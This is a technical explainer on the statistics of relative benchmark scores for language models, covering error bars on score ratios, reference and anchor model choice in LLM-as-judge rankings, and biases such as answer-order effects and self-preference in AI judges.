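A ratio inherits the noise of both its scores. Suppose luck moves the model's score by a small amount ds and the reference's by dr. The ratio R = s/r then changes by approximately

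R × (ds/s − dr/r)

Squaring this and averaging over many repetitions gives the variance of the ratio. If the two errors are independent, the cross-term averages to zero, which leaves

SE(R) ≈ R × √[(SE(s)/s)² + (SE(r)/r)²]

Statisticians call this approximation the delta method. Take a hypothetical test of 200 tasks on which a small model scores 65% and the reference scores 85%. The standard errors of the two scores are 3.4 and 2.5 percentage points, or 5.2% and 3.0% of the scores themselves. The ratio is 0.765, and its standard error is

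0.765 × √(0.052² + 0.030²) = 0.046

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.68 to 0.85. Reporting this result as "76% of the reference" gives more precision than 200 tasks can support. Halving the interval would take 800 tasks.

The calculation assumed that the errors in the two scores were independent, but models normally attempt the same tasks and tend to do badly on the same ones. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, and part of the effect cancels in the ratio. A correlation of ρ between the two models' results subtracts 2ρ × (SE(s)/s) × (SE(r)/r) from the expression under the square root. At ρ = 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 0.046 to 0.034. Miller makes the same point about the difference between two scores and recommends that evaluators always use the task-by-task results when they have them. Readers who see only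 two published percentages can't do this, because the correlation can't be calculated from the percentages alone.

A model's score also depends on luck in its answers, because the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this noise separately from the noise in the choice of questions and found that it was usually larger when comparing two models on the same questions, across many pairs of models. Averaging several attempts per question therefore helps a good deal. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if the evaluator runs each model once and ignores the fact that both answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated attempts reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

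Published error bars are often too narrow. Grouped questions, such as several about one passage, carry less information than the same number of separate questions. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

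Noise in the reference's score also shifts every model's ratio, because that score is the denominator. If an unlucky run gives the reference 82.5% instead of 85%, every ratio rises by about 3%. A model at 65% moves from 0.765 to 0.788, and one at 67% moves from 0.788 to 0.812. A developer with several models just short of 0.8 could see them all pass it at once without improving any of them.

The order of the models on that benchmark stays the same, so this noise is irrelevant to a comparison between two small models. But each model's error bar still includes it, and overlapping bars can make a real difference look like chance. Wang criticises CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, for building its error bars around one fixed reference model. When two similar models both differ greatly from the reference, comparing each with the reference is much noisier than comparing them directly. Wang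 concludes that, in general, a single error bar per model can't work for every comparison on a leaderboard.

The delta method fails when the reference scores near zero, because it assumes that luck changes the denominator by only a small fraction. Suppose the reference solves 2 of 200 tasks and another model solves 4. The ratio is 2, and the formula gives a 95% interval from −1.4 to 5.4, though a ratio of two scores can't be negative. Using the logarithm of the ratio avoids negative values but gives an interval from 0.4 to 10.8, which is too wide to be useful. If the reference had solved one task fewer, the ratio would have been 4. A reference that solves 1% of tasks in the long run has a 13% chance of solving none of 200, which would leave the ratio undefined. When the reference scores this low, evaluators should publish the counts.

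Correcting for chance causes the same problem at higher scores. A reference that scores 28% on a four-option test is only three points above the 25% expected from guessing. With 200 questions, its standard error is also about three points.

### Two reference models instead of one

Dividing by the reference model's score sets the upper end of the scale at 1. The lower end is a score of zero, or the score expected from guessing if results are corrected for chance, and few models worth testing score close to either. Evaluators can instead use a second model as the lower end.

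Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, did this to compare versions of the model during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines a rescaled score, z, for each benchmark:

z = (s − f) / (h − f)

Here f is the score of a lower reference, a model whose performance the team wanted to meet or exceed, and h is the score of an upper reference, a stronger model that was the current target. A model gets 0 if it matches the lower reference and 1 if it matches the upper. Setting f to the chance floor turns the formula into the correction for guessing, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary ratio.

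On this scale, a score of 0.8 means that a model's result is 80% of the way from the lower reference model's result to the upper one's. If the references are at 50% and 80%, a model needs 74% to get 0.8, whereas dividing 74% by the upper reference's 80% would give 0.93. Reflection kept scores below 0 and above 1, so a model at 44% would get −0.2 and one at 86% would get 1.2.

A rescaled score has meaning only relative to its two references. If the team replaced the upper reference with a model that scored 90%, the rescaled score for 74% would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Reflection moved to stronger upper references during development, but it kept both references fixed within any one set of averages, and it warns that averages are directly comparable only if they use the same references. Its description of the method gives the two models' roles but not their names, so an outsider could not convert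 a rescaled score back into a percentage. That matters less than it would on a public leaderboard, because the team used the overall score internally to choose between versions of Beam, and used the original scores to compare models on a single benchmark.

The two reference scores have to be reasonably far apart. If they are 78% and 80%, each percentage point is worth 0.5, and a model at 74% gets −2. If the supposedly stronger reference model does worse on a benchmark, h − f is negative and better models get lower scores. In an average across benchmarks, those with a smaller distance between the references get more weight, just as those with a lower reference score do in an average of ratios.

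Both reference scores add noise too. If the references score 50% and 80% on 200 tasks, with independent errors, the 30-point gap between them has a standard error of 4.5 points, or 15% of the gap. Reflection calculated its confidence intervals by redrawing the tasks at random 10,000 times and recalculating the results, but it kept the reference scores fixed each time. Reflection acknowledges that the intervals leave out uncertainty in the references.

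### What a cap at 1.0 hides

Some evaluators record every ratio above 1 as exactly 1. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did this in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, a study of "model organisms", which are language models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw or quirk so that researchers can test methods for detecting it. Such training can damage a model's other abilities. To measure the damage, they divided each organism's scores by those of its base model and capped the ratios at 1.0. The reference is the base model instead of a commercial model, but the arithmetic is the same.

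An organism can score 1.0 on this scale and still differ from the base model, although they describe 1.0 as "indistinguishable" from it. They report raw scores for 19 organisms, all made from a small open-weight model. The base model scored 38.6% on MMLU. One organism, trained to keep bringing up submarines, scored 42.8%, with a margin of error of 0.8 points. Its ratio to the base model's score is 1.11, which the cap reduces to 1.0. Two others scored 40.9% and 38.6% and also get 1.0.

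A cap also lowers averages, because it removes gains and leaves losses. Seven of the 19 organisms equalled or beat the base model on MMLU. The 19 ratios average 0.992 without the cap and 0.980 with it, so the average loss appears to be 2.0% instead of 0.8%. Noise alone can have this effect. If a model is exactly as good as its reference and the ratio has a standard error of 0.05, capped ratios will average 0.98 over many repetitions.

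The cap also shrinks error bars. For one training recipe, the study reports an average chat-quality score of 1.000 ± 0.000 in each of three groups of organisms, 34 organisms in all. Their raw scores could vary considerably and still produce that margin, as long as they stayed above the base model's. Wang and colleagues went back to the raw scores when they tested whether an organism's abilities predicted how easily an auditor could find its flaw. They did so because the cap had put "many points at exactly 1.0", and tied scores can't help explain why some organisms were easier to audit than others.

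The cap is still useful because it stops a gain in one ability from hiding damage to another. The submarine organism's chat quality fell to 5.19 from the base model's 5.34, a ratio of 0.97. Averaging this with its uncapped MMLU ratio gives 1.04, which would suggest that training did no harm. With the cap, the average is 0.99, so the loss is still visible. Reflection needed uncapped scores, because a team trying to improve a model has to see progress beyond its target. A cap would also hide a difference from a buyer comparing Ergo with Opus 5.5, because Ergo's 1.04 on DeepSWE, the one coding test it won, would become 1.0 and look like a tie.

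The cap does not correct for guessing. The base model scored 38.6% on MMLU, a four-option test, so random guessing would get 0.65 on this scale. The weakest of the 19 organisms on MMLU scored 35.5%, a ratio of 0.92, which falls to 0.77 after correcting for guessing.

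## How does the choice of comparison model change a ranking?

On a single benchmark, dividing every score by the same reference score leaves the models in the same order. When a judge instead compares each model's answers with those of a reference model, called the anchor, changing the anchor can reorder the models. The judge compares model A with the anchor and model B with the anchor, but never A with B. The evaluator has to infer which of the two is better, and that inference is much more reliable with some anchors than with others.

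### From two answers to a win rate

AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions, uses versions of GPT-4 as both anchor and judge. For each instruction, the judge compares the tested model's answer with the anchor's. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) treats the judge's preference as a probability, taken from how likely the judge is to write each answer's label next. If the tested model's label gets 0.8, the model earns 0.8 of a win, and its average over all 805 instructions is its win rate. A length-controlled version of AlpacaEval adjusts the win rate statistically because judges tend to favour longer answers.

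Arena-Hard uses harder prompts and coarser verdicts. Version 2.0 has 500 difficult questions, mainly on software and mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) explains that the judge compares each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time because order can affect the verdict. Each time, the judge returns one of five labels, from a clear win for one model to a clear win for the other. A clear win counts as three wins, a slight win as one and a tie as half.

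Suppose ten verdicts on a model include two clear wins, three slight wins, one tie and four slight losses. The win rate is

(2 × 3 + 3 + 0.5) / (2 × 3 + 3 + 1 + 4) = 9.5 / 14 = 68%

Without the extra weight for clear wins, it would be 5.5/10, or 55%.

Ranking models by these win rates relies on transitivity: if the judge prefers A to the anchor and the anchor to B, it should also prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry model makes a stronger version of this assumption. It gives each model i a strength, sᵢ, and sets the probability that i beats j at

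P(i beats j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

Under this formula, odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Evaluators estimate the models' strengths from the comparisons they have, so they don't need to compare every pair directly.

To check a ranking, researchers compare it with a more trusted one using Kendall's tau. When there are no ties,

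tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The share of model pairs that the two rankings place in opposite orders is (1 − tau)/2, where tau is Kendall's tau, so a tau of 0.8 means one pair in ten is reversed. The trusted ranking usually comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

### An anchor that beats everyone

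*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case with three models. The anchor is far stronger than A and B, and A is somewhat better than B. If the anchor wins on every prompt, A and B both have a win rate of zero, and the results don't show that A is better.

Real anchors sometimes lose, so the gap between A's and B's win rates shrinks but doesn't disappear. The next table assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that A would beat B on 60% of prompts in a direct comparison, and that the benchmark has 750 prompts. The last column divides the gap by its standard error, treating the two win rates as independent.

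| Anchor | A's win rate, % | B's win rate, % | Gap, points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between A and B | 55.1 | 44.9 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Beats B 90% of the time | 14.3 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Beats B 99% of the time | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With the midway anchor, the gap between A and B is very unlikely to be due to luck. With the strongest anchor, A and B differ by about four prompts out of 750, so a rerun could easily reverse their ranking. An anchor that nearly always loses causes the same problem, because A and B both score close to 100%.

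### Twenty-two anchors on the same prompts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the effect in March 2026 on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts. Five open-weight judges compared every pair among 22 models, producing 866,250 verdicts. For each judge, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to all the pairs. They then made 22 more rankings, each using only the comparisons with one model, as if that model had been the anchor. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

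| Anchor | Tau with the full pairwise ranking | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

Using Gemma as the comparison model, or anchor, put 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the opposite order to the full ranking, while using OpenAI's o3 reversed 21. o3 was the strongest model in the group and the worst anchor on both measures and with all five judges. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the group, was the second-worst anchor when judged against the full ranking. Agreement with the full ranking, measured by tau, was highest for anchors in the middle of the group and lower for those towards the top and bottom.

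The spread is larger in the human column, where the results table puts Qwen3 32B and o3 0.257 apart, although the paper's text gives 0.19. The choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. The five judges' full rankings had a tau of 0.333 to 0.514 with the human ranking, a range of 0.18, while changing the anchor under a single judge moved tau by 0.16 to 0.30.

Single anchors had an average tau of 0.480 with the human ranking, close to the 0.495 for DeepSeek-V3's full ranking, and needed only a tenth of the verdicts. Six anchors did better than the full ranking, though with only 22 models some of that is probably luck. Others did much worse than average, with o3 lowest at 0.324 and Qwen2.5 72B next at 0.381. The result for o3 matters most in practice, because benchmark designers often choose a strong model as the anchor.

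The same pattern appeared in rankings of 11 older models on AlpacaEval's prompts. The ranking had one of the 55 model pairs in the wrong order when the comparison model was Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B, both mid-sized open-weight models. It had 6 pairs in the wrong order with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo and 11 with Falcon 40B, an early open-weight model.

### Prompts that tell models apart

Comparing models A and B to an anchor helps to rank them only if they get different verdicts on the same prompt. If both clearly lose to the anchor, the two judgments don't show which is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues define an anchor's informativeness as the share of all combinations of a prompt and a pair of models in which the two verdicts differ. It was 45.5% for o3 and 61.1% for o3 Mini, the highest of the 22 anchors.

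The figure for o3 is low because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If the judge returned only wins, ties and losses, those prompts would not distinguish the other models from one another, and o3's informativeness could not exceed about a third. The actual figure is higher because the judge also separates clear defeats from slight ones. That extra detail may not be very reliable. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared five-label verdicts with a plain choice between two answers, and the five labels produced rankings further from the human one in almost every test.

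Informativeness determines how many prompts a benchmark needs. Take only the prompts on which A and B got different verdicts, and count how often A did better. If the models are equally good, A should do better half the time. Suppose the true figure is 55%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of informative prompts required is

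[(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 617

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the two chosen risks. Dividing by the informativeness gives the total: 1,012 prompts with an anchor at 61% and 1,372 with one at 45%. Arena-Hard has 750, so it can't reliably detect a difference of this size with any of the 22 anchors. If A does better 60% of the time, 251 to 341 prompts are enough. A statistical test that uses the size of each win as well as its direction helps somewhat, reducing the requirement at average informativeness from 1,143 prompts to 930.

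Using more prompts would not fully make up for choosing o3 as the anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew random subsets of 50 to 750 prompts and found that the average anchor's agreement with the human ranking rose with the number of prompts, reaching that of the full pairwise ranking at around 600. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the o3 anchor's agreement stayed far lower.

One possible reason is that a dominant anchor makes the ranking depend only on the kinds of prompt where it can be beaten. For example, a test might have 50 mathematics prompts and 50 writing prompts, with an anchor that neither model A nor model B can beat at mathematics. Compared directly, A gives the better answer on 45 mathematics prompts and 20 writing prompts, so it beats B by 65 to 35. Against the anchor, both models lose on every mathematics prompt. If A beats the anchor on 20 writing prompts and B on 25, B ranks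 first. A thousand prompts in the same proportions would give the same order. Averaged ratios have a similar problem, because the tests on which the reference does worst have the most weight.

### Models that are nearly equal

Benchmark designers usually defend their choice of anchor by reporting how closely their rankings match Chatbot Arena's. Xu, Gaur and colleagues point out that these checks include many easy pairs, such as a leading commercial model against a small model from two years earlier. Developers mostly use the benchmarks to compare near-identical models, such as two versions of one model trained slightly differently.

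The benchmarks agree much less with human voters when the models being compared have similar benchmark scores. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, tau was 0.869 over all pairs of models but 0.196 over pairs less than two points apart. Ignoring ties, the benchmark therefore ordered 93% of all pairs as people did, but only 60% of the close pairs, where chance would give 50%. For Arena-Hard, tau fell from 0.773 to 0.207. Recent papers report improvements of roughly two points on either benchmark, so many published gains may be in the range where the benchmarks and human voters barely agree.

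Part of this fall is unavoidable, because people's votes don't clearly separate near-equal models either. Gao and colleagues accounted for this by keeping only pairs whose 95% confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena did not overlap. Agreement still dropped sharply as the models got closer. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as judge, for example, tau was 0.25 lower for models about 40 rating points apart. At that gap, voters would be expected to prefer the stronger model 56% of the time.

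Xu, Gaur and colleagues then tested whether a better anchor would help, first without a machine judge. They took a public release of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes among 64 models and ranked the models by their results against a single anchor, trying each of the ten models with the most votes in that role. Tau between these rankings and the official one ranged from 0.583 with Claude Instant 1 as the anchor to 0.399 with gpt-4-1106-preview, AlpacaEval's official anchor. Sparse data lowers all ten figures, since a few thousand votes spread over some sixty opponents leave only dozens for each. But gpt-4-1106-preview had the most votes of the ten, so a shortage of votes can't explain why it came last.

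However, it ranked the top quarter of models better than any other anchor tested. In the human voters' results, too, anchors generally worked best on models near their own level.

The pattern was much less clear with a machine judge. Xu, Gaur and colleagues reran AlpacaEval with 20 anchors and 46 tested models. The best anchor overall was Yi-34B-Chat, from the upper middle of the range, with a tau of 0.795, and the worst was the weakest model, ChatGLM2-6B, at 0.673. Anchors from the top quarter averaged 0.745, about the same as the next quarter's 0.752. Anchors from the bottom quarter did worst on the whole set but came closest to the human order within each quarter of the tested models, including the top one. The researchers found no clear rule for choosing an anchor. For models less than two points apart, no quarter of the anchors had an average tau above 0.14.

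This only partly supports the upside-down U. The two studies may differ because none of the top-quarter anchors dominated its rivals as o3 did. One of them, GPT-4o mini, won only 45% of its comparisons with AlpacaEval's own anchor. There is good evidence for avoiding an anchor that wins or loses nearly every comparison, but much weaker evidence for matching the anchor closely to the tested models, at least when a machine does the judging.

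### Preferences that run in a circle

Anchor-based rankings would also fail if judges' preferences were circular, with model A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested for such violations of transitivity on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions for three models with large gaps between them, and on 8.5% for three similar models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, did so on 21% to 23%.

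Most of these violations involved ties rather than circles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The researchers treated any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and they counted cases such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. Without the tie band, GPT-4-Turbo's violation rates fell to between 0.25% and 2.9%. The order of the answers also had a large effect. Of the 68 violations among the three similar models, 67 were on instructions where swapping the order reversed at least one of the judge's preferences.

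Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared all 190 pairs among 20 models, using both answer orders and two calls for each order. When they averaged the results over the instructions, no circles remained, so there was no case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. When they used a single call in a random order, there was one circle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

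The rankings still depended on the anchor. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with all 20 anchors, and on average two anchors gave the same rank to 61% of models. As in the example with mathematics and writing, two models can swap places even when no models beat each other in a circle, because transitivity concerns only which model wins, while a ranking also depends on the margin. GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore predict 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude, but the observed rate was 0.72. Differences of this size can reorder models that are close together.

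Exact ranks are unstable, though, and some of the reshuffling would happen even with the same anchor. Yorke ran Arena-Hard's hard prompts three times with the same stored answers, anchor, judge and instructions. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models. Its average score moved by about a point, but several other models were within two points of it. Between any two runs, the winner changed, or a tie appeared or disappeared, on 21% of prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged four calls per comparison, which would have reduced this noise but not eliminated it.

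### Playing more opponents

The most thorough alternative is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other and the Bradley–Terry model estimates each one's strength from the results. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that this raised the Kendall agreement with Chatbot Arena from 82.1% under the fixed anchor to 86.3%, both with length-controlled results. The tournament ordered 13 of the 190 pairs of models differently from Chatbot Arena, compared with 17 for the fixed anchor. Correcting for length had made a larger difference, reducing the misplaced pairs under the fixed anchor from 35 to 17. For 20 models, the tournament needs ten times as many comparisons as the fixed anchor.

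Xu, Ruis and colleagues therefore proposed a scheme that needs fewer matches, modelled on chess tournaments that pair players with similar records. The evaluator first compares the new model with a randomly chosen model from the leaderboard on all the instructions. The evaluator then fits the Bradley–Terry strengths and chooses the next opponent, which is the model closest in strength to the newcomer among those it has not yet met. Each match improves the strength estimate and therefore the next choice of opponent. On a leaderboard of M models, the process stops after about log₂ M matches, so adding a model takes 5 matches instead of 20 on a list of 20, and 7 instead of 100 on a list of 100. In tests without the length correction, the scheme agreed with human rankings almost exactly as well as a full tournament did, and better than a fixed anchor did.

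The matching addresses the anchor problem because most of a model's comparisons are with opponents it has a fair chance of beating. But evaluating each new model still costs several times as much as it would with one anchor, and the evaluator has to keep every earlier model's answers.

WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks taken from real users, has a simpler remedy. It compares each model with three fixed anchors of different strengths and averages the three scores, which are positive if the model did better than the anchor on balance. Xu, Gaur and colleagues list the components for 21 models, including these four:

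| Model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4.39 | 40.92 | 50.15 | 28.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −1.32 | 39.06 | 47.95 | 28.56 |
| Mistral Large | −46.39 | −2.98 | 18.43 | −10.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | −46.34 | −7.28 | 14.45 | −13.05 |

Gemini ranks above Claude when GPT-4 Turbo is the comparison model, but below Claude with either of the other two. Mistral Large and Llama 3 8B are level against GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the three, but about four points apart against the two weaker ones.

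Averaging WildBench scores across the three anchors gave a tau of 0.900 with the human ranking, compared with 0.852 to 0.890 for each anchor alone. For models less than two points apart, the average had a tau of 0.455, while no single anchor had a tau above zero. But the 0.455 comes from only 11 pairs of models that were this close on the averaged score, eight of which WildBench ordered as people did.

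Using three anchors also requires three times as many judgments as using one. Xu, Gaur and colleagues returned to AlpacaEval to separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of extra judgments. They drew an anchor at random for each prompt and kept the total number of judgments the same. None of the six mixtures of anchors they tried consistently beat a single anchor. Much of WildBench's advantage may therefore come from having three times as many judgments.

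### The case for one fixed anchor

Gao and colleagues' experiments give the best evidence for keeping a single anchor. They ranked 18 models on Arena-Hard's original 500 prompts, first by comparing every pair and then by comparing each model with GPT-4-0314, OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4. With each pair judged in both answer orders, full comparison takes 153,000 judgments and the anchor method takes 17,000. Using the anchor lowered tau with Chatbot Arena only from 0.843 to 0.817 when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and raised it from 0.804 to 0.826 when GPT-4o was. For a fixed total number of judgments, using more prompts gave better rankings than using more opponents per prompt.

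Using a single anchor is a sensible way to save judgments when ranking a wide range of models, provided the anchor falls within that range. It's a poor way to choose between two versions of the same model, and usually unnecessary. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that comparing three models with one another takes no more judgments than comparing each of them with an outside anchor. A team that wants to know whether a new training method beats an old one can compare the two resulting models directly.

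The anchors in popular benchmarks are old. AlpacaEval's dates from November 2023, and WildBench's three come from 2023 and 2024. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, built the first Arena-Hard around GPT-4-0314, which it described as a strong baseline. Version 2.0 replaced it with o3-mini, from January 2025, for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. Yorke's experiments in October 2026 still used o3-mini. The recommended judge, a version of Gemini 2.5, is newer than either anchor. According to *RLBFF* (2025), it is recommended because the alternative, GPT-4.1, favoured its own maker's models.

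Because the two halves of Arena-Hard have different anchors, a model's scores on them don't show which kind of work it does better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists o3-mini at high effort with 66.1 on the hard prompts and 55.5 on creative writing. The first score is relative to the same model at its ordinary setting, and the second to Gemini. In the same tables, o3 scores 86.8 on the hard prompts and 92.4 on creative writing.

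Newer models are starting to beat the anchor too often for it to be useful. In NVIDIA's published results for its open-weight Nemotron 3 Super, three models score 73.9, 75.2 and 90.3 on Arena-Hard 2.0. Near 90%, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, a model that would beat another on 60% of prompts scores only about four points higher.

Picking a replacement need not take many evaluations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated each candidate's informativeness from just ten prompts and a random selection of the models. With as few as three models, the estimates correlated above 0.86 with those from the full benchmark, and they consistently placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative anchors.

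## What happens when the reference model also grades the answers?

Choosing a better reference model does not change the judge, which is often the reference model itself or a close relative, as in AlpacaEval and the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0. A reference model that also grades can distort a relative score by misgrading its own answers, whose marks form the denominator, or by misgrading the other models' answers.

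### Orca and the answer shown first

Mukherjee and colleagues reported that their model, Orca, retained 95% of ChatGPT's quality and 85% of GPT-4's. Both figures came from GPT-4, which marked pairs of answers out of ten on three sets of prompts:

| Prompt set | Prompts | Orca, with ChatGPT at 100 | Orca, with GPT-4 at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 80 | 101.5 | 87.7 |
| Awesome Prompts | 164 | 98.1 | 89.3 |
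| WizardLM | 218 | 84.9 | 78.4 |
| Average of the three | | 94.8 | 85.1 |

The averages count each set equally, although Orca did worst on the largest one. Weighting the sets by their number of prompts gives about 92 and 84.

In every pair, the reference's answer came first, and GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer came first. This raised the reference's marks and so lowered Orca's percentage. A footnote in the paper shows how large the effect can be. On the WizardLM prompts, Vicuna scored 77.1% of ChatGPT's total when ChatGPT's answer came first, and 84.87% when Vicuna's did. Suppose that coming first multiplies an answer's mark by f relative to coming second, and that R is the percentage without any effect of order. Then

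R / f = 77.1 and R × f = 84.87

Multiplying the two equations gives R = √(77.1 × 84.87) = 80.9, and dividing them gives f = √(84.87 / 77.1) = 1.05. Coming first raised the score by about 5%, even though GPT-4 had been explicitly instructed not to let the order affect its judgment. The published order lowered Vicuna's score by nearly four points. If the same factor applied to Orca, its 94.8 would become 99.5 and its 85.1 would become 89.3.

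Other biases probably helped Orca. Mukherjee and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 prefers longer answers, and that models trained on its responses tend to write them. On multiple-choice exams, which need no judge, Orca averaged 41.7%, against 47.2% for ChatGPT and 62.0% for GPT-4. That is 88% of ChatGPT's score but only 67% of GPT-4's. The exams test different skills from the chat prompts, so the drop from 85% to 67% doesn't measure the judge's bias directly.

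The order in which answers appear affects some judges far more than others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) swapped the order of two news summaries. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and a small Llama 2 model in 89%. Newer small judges are steadier. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that the open-weight Qwen 3 4B kept the same verdict 83% of the time, and 91% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. Judging each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does, largely cancels the effect, but if a judge reverses 89% of its choices, the averaged results contain very little information about which answer is better.

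### LLaVA and a judge that could not see

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and compared it with a text-only version of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer from written captions and the positions of objects in each image. LLaVA answered from the image itself. GPT-4 then marked both answers out of ten, again using the written descriptions.

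LLaVA scored 85.1% of GPT-4's total on 90 questions about 30 photographs. It scored 96.5% on questions that required reasoning and 75.3% on requests for a detailed description. On 60 questions about 24 more varied images, including memes and paintings, it scored 67.3%, while two earlier models, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, scored 38.1% and 19.1%.

GPT-4 had also generated LLaVA's 158,000 training examples, and the 90 questions came from the same procedure, so LLaVA's higher score on them may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of question. The set-up also favoured GPT-4, because its own answers were based on the same text it used for grading. If LLaVA described a real object that the captions left out, GPT-4 could not confirm it.

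The developers had GPT-4 mark one set of LLaVA's answers three times, and the overall score varied by only 0.3 points. This rules out much random noise in the marking, but repeated marking would not reveal a consistent bias toward one style of answer. The percentages also can't reach zero, because the lowest possible mark was 1. If the reference gets 9, a worthless answer gets 11%. LLaVA scored 21.5% before its developers trained it to follow instructions.

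### When a judge is right to prefer itself

When a frontier model prefers its own answers to a small model's, it is usually right. Self-preference bias is only the part of that preference that answer quality doesn't justify. If GPT-4's answers are better on 80 prompts out of 100 and it chooses them on 85, only the extra five are evidence of bias. To detect that excess, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from GPT-4.

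Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of the summaries they compared, so they used a consistency check. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised news articles from two collections, then compared their own summaries with the others'. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged only by quality and agreed about it, their confidence in their own summaries would add up to 1. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 0.6, GPT-3.5 would give its own 0.4. For every pair of models, the total was above 1. At least one model in each pair therefore favoured its own summaries, but we can't tell from the total which one did, or whether the two had different ideas of a good summary.

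They also found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred it, though the researchers acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

Later studies tried harder to separate bias from quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with verifiable answers and counted a judge's vote for its own answer as harmful only if that answer was objectively worse. Even these harmful votes may not be due to bias, because the questions a judge gets wrong tend to be hard, and a judge that can't answer a question correctly may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

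*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) dealt with this by adding a comparison. It takes questions that the judge answered wrongly and measures how often the judge votes for its own wrong answer. It then substitutes a wrong answer from another model of similar ability and measures how often the judge votes for that. The test statistic is the average of

P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for the other model's wrong answer)

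If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's wrong answers 38% of the time, nearly all of its apparent self-preference is ordinary error. After correcting for such error across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found even less self-preference. They had four models write drafts from instructions that a program can check. When a draft broke an instruction, they offered a correction that the program had confirmed as valid. Models biased towards their own text should have resisted the correction, but the researchers found little or no resistance.

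No such program exists for open-ended answers, so researchers often use other models to judge their quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the verdicts of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its standard. The weakness of this method is that it counts any preference the three models share as quality.

Two 2026 studies comparing judges reached different conclusions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its marks for its own selections and its marks for others', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for such differences in quality, the study found no significant self-preference on any of its marking criteria. But the judges varied a good deal, so the average could be near zero even if some judges favour their own selections and others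 favour those of other models.

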